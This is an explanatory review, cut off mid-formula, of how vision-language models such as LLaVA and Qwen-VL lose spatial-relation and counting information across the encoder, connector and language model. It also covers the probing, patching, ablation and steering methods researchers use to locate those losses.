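# Where vision-language models lose spatial and count information between the image encoder and the answer

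## What happens between an image and an answer, and what does it mean to lose information on the way?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question, and writes text in reply. Commercial assistants such as GPT-5 accept images this way, and so do open models such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. Anyone can download the open models, so researchers can inspect their internal states. Most open models have the same three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), a *connector* converts those vectors into the form that a language model takes as input, and the *language model* processes them along with the question and produces the answer.

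A vision-language model can describe a kitchen fluently and in detail but still say the mug is on the wrong side of the bowl, or report five spoons where there are three. The error could arise in any of the model's three parts, and which part it is determines what kind of retraining would help.

### The errors

The best-known early measurement comes from What's Up, a set of 820 photographs introduced by Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* Each group of four photographs shows the same two household objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on a table, under it, to its left and to its right. A model had to pick the right caption from four that differed only in the preposition. Because every arrangement appears equally often, a model that assumes mugs sit on tables does no better than guessing, which scores 25%. The best of the 18 models tested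 reached 47.8%. CLIP ViT-L/14, a close relative of the encoder inside LLaVA, got 26.1%. Human experts made no mistakes on a sample.

The strongest models now answer almost every question on that test correctly. In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report 99.5% for GPT-5 and 99.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. They conclude that single-image relations are largely a solved problem, which seems too generous because the same two models scored 87.0% and 76.0% on ordinary indoor scenes that the team annotated, with six possible relations between two objects. Smaller open models, whose internals researchers study most often, do worse even on the old photographs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies on What's Up from 44% (Pixtral-12B) to 88% (Qwen3-VL-8B), although four of its five models were nearly perfect on synthetic shapes.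 Deng and colleagues report 98.7% for an even smaller Qwen3-VL, so the way the question is posed probably accounts for some of the spread.

Depth is harder than left and right. *CueClash* (2026) tests three-dimensional relations, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 85% of its questions correctly from the image. The model's answers still leaned toward what the flat picture suggests, by a margin of 18 to 21 points, mostly on relations that compare sizes across depth or depend on what one object hides.

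Counting remains unsolved. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-VL, to count black dots and objects in photographs. With up to four dots, every model was almost always right. The largest number of dots that a model could count exactly at least 80% of the time ranged from 3 to 150 across models. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave the exact number 52% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so 11% of the time. Past their limits, the models mostly undercounted.

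### One image, one question

We can see where such errors could arise by giving LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a black tabletop, with a mug on the left, a bowl on the right and three spoons in front, and asking, "Is the mug to the left or to the right of the bowl?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the model from deliberately simple parts in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, and it has become a standard model to study in this kind of research.

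LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Its vision encoder, a type of network called a vision transformer, cuts the image into 576 square patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 pixels wide. Each patch enters the encoder as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours) and leaves as a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder's many layers pass information between patches, so each final vector also reflects other parts of the image.

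LLaVA uses the image encoder from CLIP, which was trained to match whole images to their captions. CLIP represents each image as a single vector for this matching, and Kamath and colleagues scored that vector against the four captions. LLaVA instead uses the encoder's 576 patch vectors, so CLIP's near-chance result on What's Up doesn't show whether the patch vectors contain the spatial relation.

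Next comes the connector. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, write the LLaVA type as

C(x) = W₂ · GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is one patch vector, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and GELU is a smooth function that damps negative values. The connector applies this formula to each patch separately, so no information moves between patches at this step. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, out come 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of the language model's own word vectors. These are the *visual tokens*.

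The model then arranges the grid of visual tokens in a single line, row by row, and puts the question after them. With a prompt of 20 text tokens (words or pieces of words), the language model receives a table of 596 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. Suppose the mug's centre falls in row 12, column 7 of the image grid, and the bowl's in row 12, column 18. The mug's token is the 271st in the line and the bowl's is the 282nd, while the token for the patch directly beneath the mug's is the 295th, 24 places after the mug's. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, find that LLaVA's language model reconstructs an approximate grid from this line.

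Inside the language model, every token has a vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its result back to them. Attention, one of the computations in a layer, copies information between tokens' vectors, but only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last token of the prompt, the *answer position*. A final matrix, the output layer, turns that vector into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary, including "left" and "right", and the model compares these scores.

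The image comes before the question, and attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the visual tokens go through every layer unaffected by what the user asked. They may come to encode many facts about the mug, bowl and spoons, but it is at the question's tokens that the model has to select the one fact that answers the spatial question, and the result has to reach the last of those tokens.

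Models that reason before they reply complicate this account. When Jia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for only a number, it still generated a median of 480 hidden tokens per answer. Such a model produces its answer hundreds of steps after the prompt, from a position at the end of its own reasoning.

### Connectors

The connector in LLaVA keeps every patch, but other designs do not. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists the shapes before and after the connector for three open models, each given 576 patches. The last column gives the number of values leaving the connector divided by the number entering it.

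| Model | Connector | Encoder output | Visual tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | two-layer network on each patch | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | merges 2 × 2 patches | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 0.7 |
| Idefics2 | resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 0.4 |

A merging connector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches and maps them, through a small network, to a single token. This shrinks the grid from 24 by 24 to 12 by 12. In the tabletop photograph, the mug moves to row 6, column 4 of the smaller grid, and each token covers a square 28 pixels wide. Differences between the four patches in that square survive only if the merged vector encodes them. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5 takes larger, 448-pixel images and reduces its encoder's grid in the same way, from 32 by 32 to 16 by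 16, or 256 tokens.

A resampler instead holds a fixed set of learned vectors, called queries, and each query gathers a weighted mixture from all the patches. The output has as many tokens as there are queries, whatever the size of the image, and no token belongs to a particular place on the grid. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (2026) traces the design to two earlier models, Flamingo with 64 queries and BLIP-2 with 32. The design is appealing because the language model needs less computation to process a shorter sequence. Liu and colleagues nonetheless used a simple per-patch network and outperformed InstructBLIP, which uses a resampler, on most of the benchmarks they compared. They trained their network on 558,000 image-caption pairs, while InstructBLIP's resampler was trained on 129 million.

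The ratios in the table are weak evidence about information loss. LLaVA's connector produces four times as many numbers as it receives, but it can still scramble or drop information. A merged token can keep all the useful information from four nearly identical patches of black tabletop.

Some recent models also pass visual information to the language model by a second route. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a merging connector like the one above, plus additional connectors that take vectors from three intermediate levels of the encoder and add them to the visual tokens' states in the first three language-model layers. Qwen's developers borrowed the idea from an earlier system, DeepStack, which originally fed in extra tokens from higher-resolution crops. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that Qwen's version adds neither tokens nor resolution,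 only vectors from other encoder depths. Even so, a detail missing from the main visual tokens may reach the language model through these added vectors.

### Which parts learn together

Developers usually start with an encoder already trained on images and captions and a language model already trained on text, so only the connector begins with random weights. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that LLaVA's developers first train only the connector, to help the language model reproduce captions. They then train the connector and the language model on questions and answers about images, while the encoder stays frozen. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla say the encoder is typically frozen, partly because fine-tuning it can be unstable.

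The Qwen models are trained differently. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's developers pretrained the encoder in the style of CLIP, then trained all three parts jointly on questions about images. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained everything in three further stages on about 2.1 trillion more.

A LLaVA-style encoder has never been updated in response to a wrong answer about left and right, and the captions it learned from offered little help. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection of captioned images. A Qwen encoder has, at least in principle, been updated in response to such answers, which is one reason to expect different results from the two families.

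### Position, relation, count

The tabletop photograph contains three kinds of fact that vision-language models tend to get wrong. The mug's *position* is row 12, column 7 on the full grid. Its *relation* to the bowl is "left of", as the viewer sees it, which follows from comparing their columns. The *count* of spoons is three.

Spatial relations and counts depend on different information. A model can judge a relation correctly from imprecise positions. For example, a mug placed five columns too far to the right may still be left of the bowl. But the model must track which object is in which position, because swapping the two reverses the answer, and it could make that mistake even if it knew both columns exactly. Counting doesn't require coordinates, but the model must keep the objects separate. A spoon may cover a dozen patches, so the number of spoon-like tokens doesn't reliably indicate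 the number of spoons, and two touching spoons inside one merged token may look like one. A stage can therefore preserve one kind of information and damage another, and an experiment on positions provides little evidence about counts.

### Three meanings of "lost"

Researchers mean quite different things when they say that a model "loses" spatial information. Let h stand for all the vectors at some stage, and r for a spatial fact, such as the mug being left of the bowl.

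The information may be *absent*, meaning that no computation on h predicts r any better than a guess made without the image. Resizing can cause this before the encoder even starts. When a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to LLaVA's 336, each patch covers about 167 of the original pixels across, so a distant pair of thin spoons may merge into a smudge. Later stages cannot recover the lost fact unless image information reaches them by another route, as in Qwen3-VL. The model may still answer correctly, because mugs usually do sit on tables, which is why Kamath and colleagues balanced their photographs. The fix has to come earlier, through higher resolution, more tokens or a differently trained encoder. In Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's tests of locating objects, a model with a standard encoder trained to classify images averaged 13.9, and one with a similar encoder further trained to detect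 objects averaged 43.7. The second encoder also took in far larger images and passed on 4,096 tokens instead of 196, so its training cannot explain the whole difference. A bigger detection encoder with the same input scored only 13.1.

The information may also be present in a form that the next stage cannot use. Some computation on h recovers r, but the connector or the language model does not perform it. An encoder might record the mug's column as a pattern in its vectors, but a connector trained on captions that seldom mention sides might map that pattern to something the language model treats as noise. Li and colleagues use "information loss" broadly and note that some of what they measure could be a changed representation rather than true loss. If the information is still present, retraining the connector or the language model's early layers might be enough, and building a better encoder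 could be wasted effort.

In the remaining case, the information is readable but *not used*. The language model represents "left of" in a form its own layers can process, perhaps even at the answer position, but still writes "right" because of a bias learned from text or because a stronger signal overrides it. The layers that need changing are then the late ones, which turn the represented information into a word. Something like this may be common in counting. Jia and colleagues, drawing on two other studies from 2026, describe the count as present in the visual features but misread at the output.

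Information that the language model cannot extract is hard to distinguish from information it can extract but does not use, because what matters in the end is what the language model itself can extract. If a small trained classifier, called a probe, easily extracts "left of" from layer 20, that shows only that the probe can do so. Successful repairs are ambiguous too. If training the language model alone fixes the answers, the fault may have been in the language model all along, or the language model may have learned to decode an awkward signal that a better connector would have delivered cleanly.

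## How do researchers tell what a stage holds and whether the model uses it?

To test whether some stage of LLaVA holds the relation between the mug and the bowl, researchers can train a probe on that stage's vectors while the model itself stays frozen. They might collect 2,000 photographs, half of them with the mug on the left, run the model on each, and save one vector h per photograph. They train the probe to predict "left" or "right" from most of these vectors, then measure how often it is correct on the rest. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear version as

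p = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a learned matrix with one row per label, b holds one learned offset per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks "left" if the total exceeds a threshold. A fact is *decodable* if a probe of a stated kind can predict it for new images.

### What changes a probe's score

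A probe on the image tokens and a probe on the last token of the prompt can give opposite results for the same model. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026), a study of questions about documents, reports that probes on image tokens stayed close to chance for most models and tasks, while probes on the last prompt token did poorly in the early layers and much better in the later ones. The image tokens may still have held the information. The question doesn't affect those tokens, so if the question changes from image to image, a probe that reads only them has no information about which objects the label refers to.

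Researchers often average all the visual tokens into one vector before probing, which blends the mug's token with hundreds of tokens of black tabletop. *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026) avoids this by training a separate probe for every token position at every layer, but each probe then reads only one small part of the picture.

The form of the probe also affects how we should interpret its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% right, and a probe with a hidden layer, which can combine the numbers in h in more complicated ways, got 97.3%. To measure how much each probe could learn without help from grammar, they built a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising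 which label went with each word. The linear probe got 71.2% on this task and the probe with a hidden layer got 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real score and the control score *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so the more flexible probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). However, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for such a control task is a pure memoriser, so the control may be too unlike a real task to serve as a baseline.

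Probe studies of vision-language models often use a simpler control, shuffling the correct labels among the training images. This detects a probe that can fit any labels, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control on text models, shuffling labels only among states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe that has learned only which positions tend to succeed then does no better than its control. The equivalent for our photographs would be to shuffle labels only among pictures of the same two objects.

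The number of training examples can raise or lower a probe's score. LLaVA's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand examples perfectly, so only the score on new images counts. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and then 400, the part-of-speech probes became more selective and lost little accuracy. Accuracy dropped substantially on a harder task, finding which word in a sentence depends on which. A poor score may therefore mean only that the probe was trained on too few examples.

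Researchers usually probe every layer and report the best score. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) treats that score as exploratory unless the researchers choose the layer on separate data, because the highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

### Why a later layer can score higher

Probe scores often rise from layer to layer, which makes it tempting to conclude that the later layers contain more information about the image. Usually they can't. A theorem called the *data processing inequality*, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, discuss at length, states that

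I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here X is the input to a computation t, Y is the fact of interest, and I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For any t, the output cannot hold more information about Y than X does.

LLaVA's connector computes its output only from the 576 vectors that leave the vision encoder, and the language model computes the visual tokens' later states from the connector's output. Those later states therefore can't hold more information about whether a mug is left of a bowl than the 576 vectors together do. Suppose a linear probe for this relation scores 62% on the encoder's output and 88% on the visual tokens at layer 15 (invented numbers). The layers in between have put information that was already there into a form that a linear probe can read, so the 62% understates what the encoder delivered. A falling score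 is harder to interpret, because the information may have been lost or may only have become harder to read.

The inequality covers all the vectors at a stage together, so a single token can still gain information when attention copies it in from other tokens. At the start of the language model, the answer position holds only the vector for the last piece of the prompt, which is the same for every photograph, so a probe there can do no better than chance. A rising score at that position means information about the image is arriving. Visual tokens can gain information in the same way. In the tabletop photograph, the bowl's token comes after the mug's, so inside the language model information can pass from the mug's token to the bowl's but not back.

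Position codes are another exception. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources a model could use to work out left and right: the content of the patches, the position code that the vision encoder attaches to each patch, and the positions and order that the language model assigns to the visual tokens. If the vector for the mug's patch contained nothing about its column, a probe on that vector alone would fail. After the language model processes the token as the 271st in line, the token's state may reflect that place, and the same probe may succeed. The token order was already available, but the probe on the patch vector didn't receive it. Models such as Qwen3-VL can also bring in new image information, because they feed extra encoder vectors into the early layers.

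Xu and colleagues define a measure that describes what probes do better than mutual information does. Their *V-information* is the information that a limited reader can use, where the reader is a set V of allowed functions, such as all linear probes. They first define the uncertainty that remains after the best function in V has seen X:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) over all f in V

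where f[x](y) is the probability that f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. V-information is the drop in uncertainty that X brings compared with seeing nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If "left" and "right" are equally common, the uncertainty without the image is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives probability 0.6 to the correct answer, 0.74 bits of uncertainty remain, so the V-information is 0.26 bits. If the best linear probe on a later layer always gives 0.9, the V-information rises to 0.85 bits.

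Xu and colleagues use an encrypted message to explain how computation can create usable information. In principle, the ciphertext contains everything that the plain text does, but a reader with ordinary abilities can use the message only after it is decrypted. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) agrees about the effect but rejects that description, because the computation only makes existing information more usable.

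Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained linear probes to classify images from the vectors before and after LLaVA's connector. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 71.97% before the connector and 70.83% after it. The connector evidently keeps an image's category readable. Naming the main object doesn't require knowing where it is, so the result doesn't show whether the connector also preserves positions.

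A probe only approximates the model's remaining layers. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that this approximation is close at the final state, because only a linear output layer follows. Information that a linear readout can't extract there can't affect the answer. Even there, the probe's weights can take any values, while the output layer's weights for "left" and "right" are fixed.

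### Swapping vectors between two photographs

To find out whether the answer depends on a state, researchers change the state and watch the answer. In *activation patching*, also called interchange intervention, they take the new state from the model's own run on a different input. For left and right, the usual pair is a photograph and its mirror image, with the same question about both:

1. Run the model on the mirrored photograph, in which the mug is on the right, and save the vectors at a chosen layer and chosen tokens.
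2. Run it on the original, in which the mug is on the left, and stop at that layer.
3. Overwrite the chosen vectors with the saved ones and leave all the others alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* writes the patched answer as

ŷ = f(x; h_ℓ ← h_ℓ(x′))

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the patched vectors carried something that the later layers use to choose between the two. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the patched answer matches the one that the swap should produce. If 80 of 100 pairs switch to "right" as expected, the accuracy is 0.80. The *Dual Mechanisms* study averages the probability of the expected answer instead, which also registers partial shifts.

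Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, measure the shift as a fraction. They take the change in the probability of the original answer caused by the patch and divide it by the change caused by showing the model the mirrored photograph. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it had the full effect of the mirror. As a control, they patched in vectors from a recoloured photograph, but the resulting fractions ranged from about −20 to 20, which makes the control weak. This is probably because recolouring barely changes a left-or-right answer, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

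How to interpret a failed patch depends on which tokens were patched. Kang and colleagues found that patching the image tokens had a strong effect in the early layers that faded in later layers as the text tokens took over. A patch on the image tokens at layer 25 may therefore do nothing because the relation has already moved elsewhere. In the *Dual Mechanisms* experiments on synthetic images, patching only the tokens covering the objects did not reliably change the answer, but patching those tokens together with the surrounding strips of background did. If the researchers had patched only the object tokens, they might have concluded that the visual tokens held nothing the model used.

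A successful patch can also mislead. With only two possible answers, any damage that makes the model guess will change many "left" answers to "right". Cui and colleagues changed the encoder's position code but not the pixels. Mirroring the code reversed most left-or-right answers, but so did shifting it by half the width of the grid. They also used four-option questions, where a damaged model can be wrong in more than one way, to see whether the changed answers named the opposite side.

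Some studies replace the second photograph with noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time and measures how far the correct answer's score recovers relative to the wrong answer's. This tests whether the component is enough to bring the answer back. The reverse experiment, putting a component's corrupted value into a normal run, tests whether the model needs that component. Paired photographs give a more specific result because only the relation is meant to differ, but not every relation has a pair. For example, mirroring a photograph can't test depth because the front object stays in front.

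Researchers also tend to patch only questions that the model answers correctly, as *Dual Mechanisms* does in its controlled experiments. Such experiments show how the model reaches correct answers, but its failures may happen elsewhere in the model.

### Removing, adding and reading out

*Ablation* removes something from the model and checks whether performance drops. Setting vectors to zero can produce states that the model never encounters in normal use, so researchers often substitute an average. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces layer outputs with their averages over other examples, separately for image and text tokens, to find which layers matter for each. A large drop shows that the model needed what the researchers removed, or something close to it. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere.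 In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) removed the direction in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's states that best separated "left" from "right", and accuracy on left-or-right questions fell only from 82.4% to 82.2%. The model clearly used the image for those questions, so the team concluded that it represents the relation redundantly.

*Steering* adds a vector to a state and watches which way the answer moves. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) gives the operation as

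h ← h + α(c_target − c_source)

where c_target and c_source are vectors that represent, say, the right and left sides, and α sets the strength. A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so the study subtracts the effect of a random vector of the same length. The correction can be large. Kang and colleagues steered 11 models toward the wrong side and reversed their left-or-right preference on a median of about 64% of questions, while random vectors reversed it on 29.5%. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction. Whether the model normally puts image information there is a separate matter.

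The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to an earlier state to see which words rank highest there. It needs no training and uses the model's own vocabulary. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) used it to build a probe for questions about an object's colour, material or shape. For each visual token inside the object's outline, they checked how many competing words ("red", "blue") ranked below the correct one ("yellow"), then trained a small classifier on these scores across all layers. On more than 6,000 images, the classifier found the relevant evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

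They also allowed for the probe's mistakes by running it on altered images, some with the object made easier to see, for example by drawing a box around it, and some with it made harder to see, for example by blurring it. Suppose the probe finds evidence in 70% of errors on the original images, 80% on the clearer ones and 20% on the degraded ones (invented numbers). The true share then lies between 1 − 0.30/0.80 = 62.5% and 0.70/0.80 = 87.5%, if the altered images are a fair guide to how often the probe is wrong. On the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

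The lens suits colours better than positions, because there is a word for yellow but none for "row 12, column 7". A visual token also can't favour "left" as an answer to a question that comes after it. At the answer position, a high rank for "left" in a middle layer would show that the output layer could already have produced the right word from that layer. A low rank shows little, since middle layers may encode the relation in a form that only later layers turn into words.

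Researchers can also test a component by bypassing the others. Jing and colleagues gave LLaVA's language model a correct written description in place of the image. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 87.4% to 100% on questions about whether an object was present, but fell from 67.6% to 63.2% on questions about relations between objects. The 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy on relations rose from 56.4% to 84.3%. The test shows what the language model can do with facts in words, not what it can do with visual tokens.

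Finally, they can train one component and freeze the rest, often with LoRA, which adds small updates to chosen weight matrices. An improvement from such training may not show where the problem was. Liao and colleagues trained only the neurons that seemed to carry Qwen's signal for "above" and "below", on about 300 questions. Accuracy rose sharply, but training randomly chosen neurons in the same layers worked almost as well, so they discarded the experiment as evidence about location.

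### Blanking the image

Liao and colleagues' main experiment shows how probing and steering can mislead even when their results agree. They used questions from ViewSpatial-Bench that ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's point of view. Of these, 518 had answers on the left–right axis, 376 on the above–below axis and 153 on the front–back axis. For each axis, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between the two directions.

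Their probe read the state at the answer position in each layer. They compressed its 3,584 numbers to 50, trained a linear classifier on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every question had been tested. They then asked the same questions with the photograph replaced by a grey rectangle, a black image, random noise, the photograph's own patches in scrambled order, or a real photograph from a different question on the same axis. The table gives the probe's best score, with its score on shuffled labels in brackets, and the model's accuracy averaged over the two possible answers, all in percent.

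| Axis | Probe | Real photo | Grey | Black | Noise | Scrambled | Wrong photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right | 84.9 (57) | 82.6 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
| Above–below | 94.1 (63) | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Front–back | 77.2 (55) | 31.6 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

Accuracy on left and right fell to chance without the photograph, so the model had been using it. On above and below, the model did equally well with a grey rectangle in place of the photograph. Liao and colleagues had also amplified the above–below signal inside the model, which raised its unaveraged accuracy from 58.5% to 79%. The same amplification gained 19 points with the grey rectangle, almost as much as the 21 it gained with the photograph. Without the grey-rectangle test, a researcher using the probe and the amplification would have reported hidden spatial knowledge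 and a way to unlock it.

Liao and colleagues explain the 94.1% by a habit of answering "above", which the probe can read from the state. That seems incomplete, because a habit that was the same for every question could not help a probe separate the "above" questions from the "below" ones. Something in the state must vary with the correct answer. Apart from the image, the likeliest source is the question, since a model can guess from the names alone that a ceiling lamp is above a desk. The model's 70% with no image supports this. But the team blanked the image only when testing the answers and the amplification, and reports no probe score for the blank image, so some of the 94.1% could still come from the photograph, in a form that doesn't reach the answer.

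On front and back, the model did worse than chance with the photograph and close to chance without it, so it was extracting something about depth from the image and then giving the opposite answer. A probe can't reveal this, because it is trained on the correct labels and fits whichever sign matches them. The reversal depends on the kind of question. When asked whether one object was in front of another in the What's Up photographs, the same model scored 99.5% with the image and about 50% without it. Liao and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because the benchmark's convention for "front" conflicts with the one the model learned.

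They repeated the tests on 13 more models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, including versions of InternVL3, Gemma-3 and Pixtral. In the capable models, probes distinguished above from below with 87% to 97% accuracy, but the answers still barely depended on the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were 94.6% correct, so the wording of this benchmark's questions must be nearly enough to answer them. The capable group excludes models such as SmolVLM-2.2B, Gemma-3-4B and SpaceQwen-3B, which were near chance on left and right.

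### A gap with four explanations

In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests a model on 1,000 questions about whether one object is to the left or right of another. The correct answer is "left" for half of them, and the questions come in two wordings. For each wording, the researcher trains a linear probe on the model's activations at the answer position in layer 20. Each probe predicts the correct answer for 95% of new questions, but only 51% when trained on shuffled labels. The model itself answers 50% correctly. At least four explanations fit these results.

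The probe may be relying on something other than the relation in the image. If the 1,000 questions come from 50 scenes, it could identify a scene from its training set and give the answer it learned for that scene. Shuffled labels would not expose this. The researcher can test the probe on scenes left out of its training set, and can retrain it with the image blanked.

The relation may also be in the state in a form that the later layers don't use. To test this, the researcher can push the state along the probe's direction. If the answers change no more than under random pushes of the same size, the later layers are probably insensitive to that direction. They might still use the relation along another direction. Liao and colleagues found that the direction a probe reads best was about a third as effective for steering as the difference between averages.

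Another possibility is that the later layers use the relation, but a preference for one word overrides it. Suppose the model answers "left" to 480 of the 500 questions where that is correct and to 480 of the 500 where the answer is "right". It answers 480 + 20 = 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, or 50%. The researcher can compare the model's scores for "left" and "right" before it chooses between them. If the margin in favour of "left" is reliably smaller when the answer is "right", requiring a larger margin before answering "left" would fix most of the errors.

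The model may instead attach the relation to the wrong object. Suppose one wording asks where the mug is relative to the bowl, the other asks where the bowl is relative to the mug, and the model gives the mug's side both times. It gets about 98% on one wording and 2% on the other, which averages to 50%. The probe for each wording still scores 95%, because it learned from correct labels whether to reverse the mug's side. Cui and colleagues found that in most of the errors remaining in their tests, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about. Researchers can check for this by scoring the two wordings separately.

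## Is the information already missing when it leaves the vision encoder?

LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from captions that seldom mention where things are, so the encoder is an obvious place to look when a model says a mug is on the wrong side of a bowl. To investigate this, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark in *Eyes Wide Shut?* from pairs of images that get nearly the same vector from CLIP but clearly different vectors from DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions. For each pair, they identified a visible difference by eye and wrote a question about it. A model earned a point only if it answered correctly for both images. Every model they tested struggled, including GPT-4V.

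The benchmark shows that models do badly on image pairs that CLIP barely distinguishes, but the difference may still be in CLIP's output. Two vectors of 1,024 numbers can be nearly identical and still differ reliably in a few entries, which a later layer could learn to use. The benchmark also selects its pairs by comparing CLIP's single vector for each image, not the patch vectors that LLaVA uses.

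*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares vision encoders with the full models built on them across six tasks, including judging depth and matching points between images. The full models often scored near chance even though their encoders represented the information the tasks required, and their multiple-choice answers resembled those of a model that couldn't see the image. One example uses a DINO encoder, from the same family as the one used to reveal CLIP's weaknesses, so changing the encoder would not have been enough. The team also trained probes at every layer of the full models and got about the same accuracy as from the encoder alone. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the encoder's output.

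### Counting up to four

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for counts and spatial arrangement. They used PaintSkills, a set of computer-generated images that spreads objects evenly over the picture, so assuming a typical arrangement, such as a person sitting on a chair, doesn't help the model. In the counting task, each image contained one to four objects of a kind, and the model picked the number from four options, so guessing scores 25%.

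The team trained three linear probes, one on the average of the encoder's patch vectors, one on the average of the connector's output, and one on the average of the vectors leaving the language model. They measured the accuracy of each probe and of the model's written answer. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Language-model probe | Written answer |
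|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 7B | 96.6 | 95.3 | 26.0 | 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6 | 95.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Chandhok and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model. BLIP-2's collapse probably has a simpler cause, its lack of instruction training. InstructBLIP, which had that training, reached 82.0% with the same encoder score. The other four models still scored 12 to 19 points below their encoder probes. The probe on the language model's output did no better than the written answer, which suggests that these models lost the number before the output layer.

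Averaging suits counting well. Suppose that each spoon in the tabletop photograph covers about 12 patches, and let s be the typical difference between the vector for a spoon patch and the vector for a tabletop patch. Then n spoons shift the average of the 576 vectors by roughly

12 · n · s / 576

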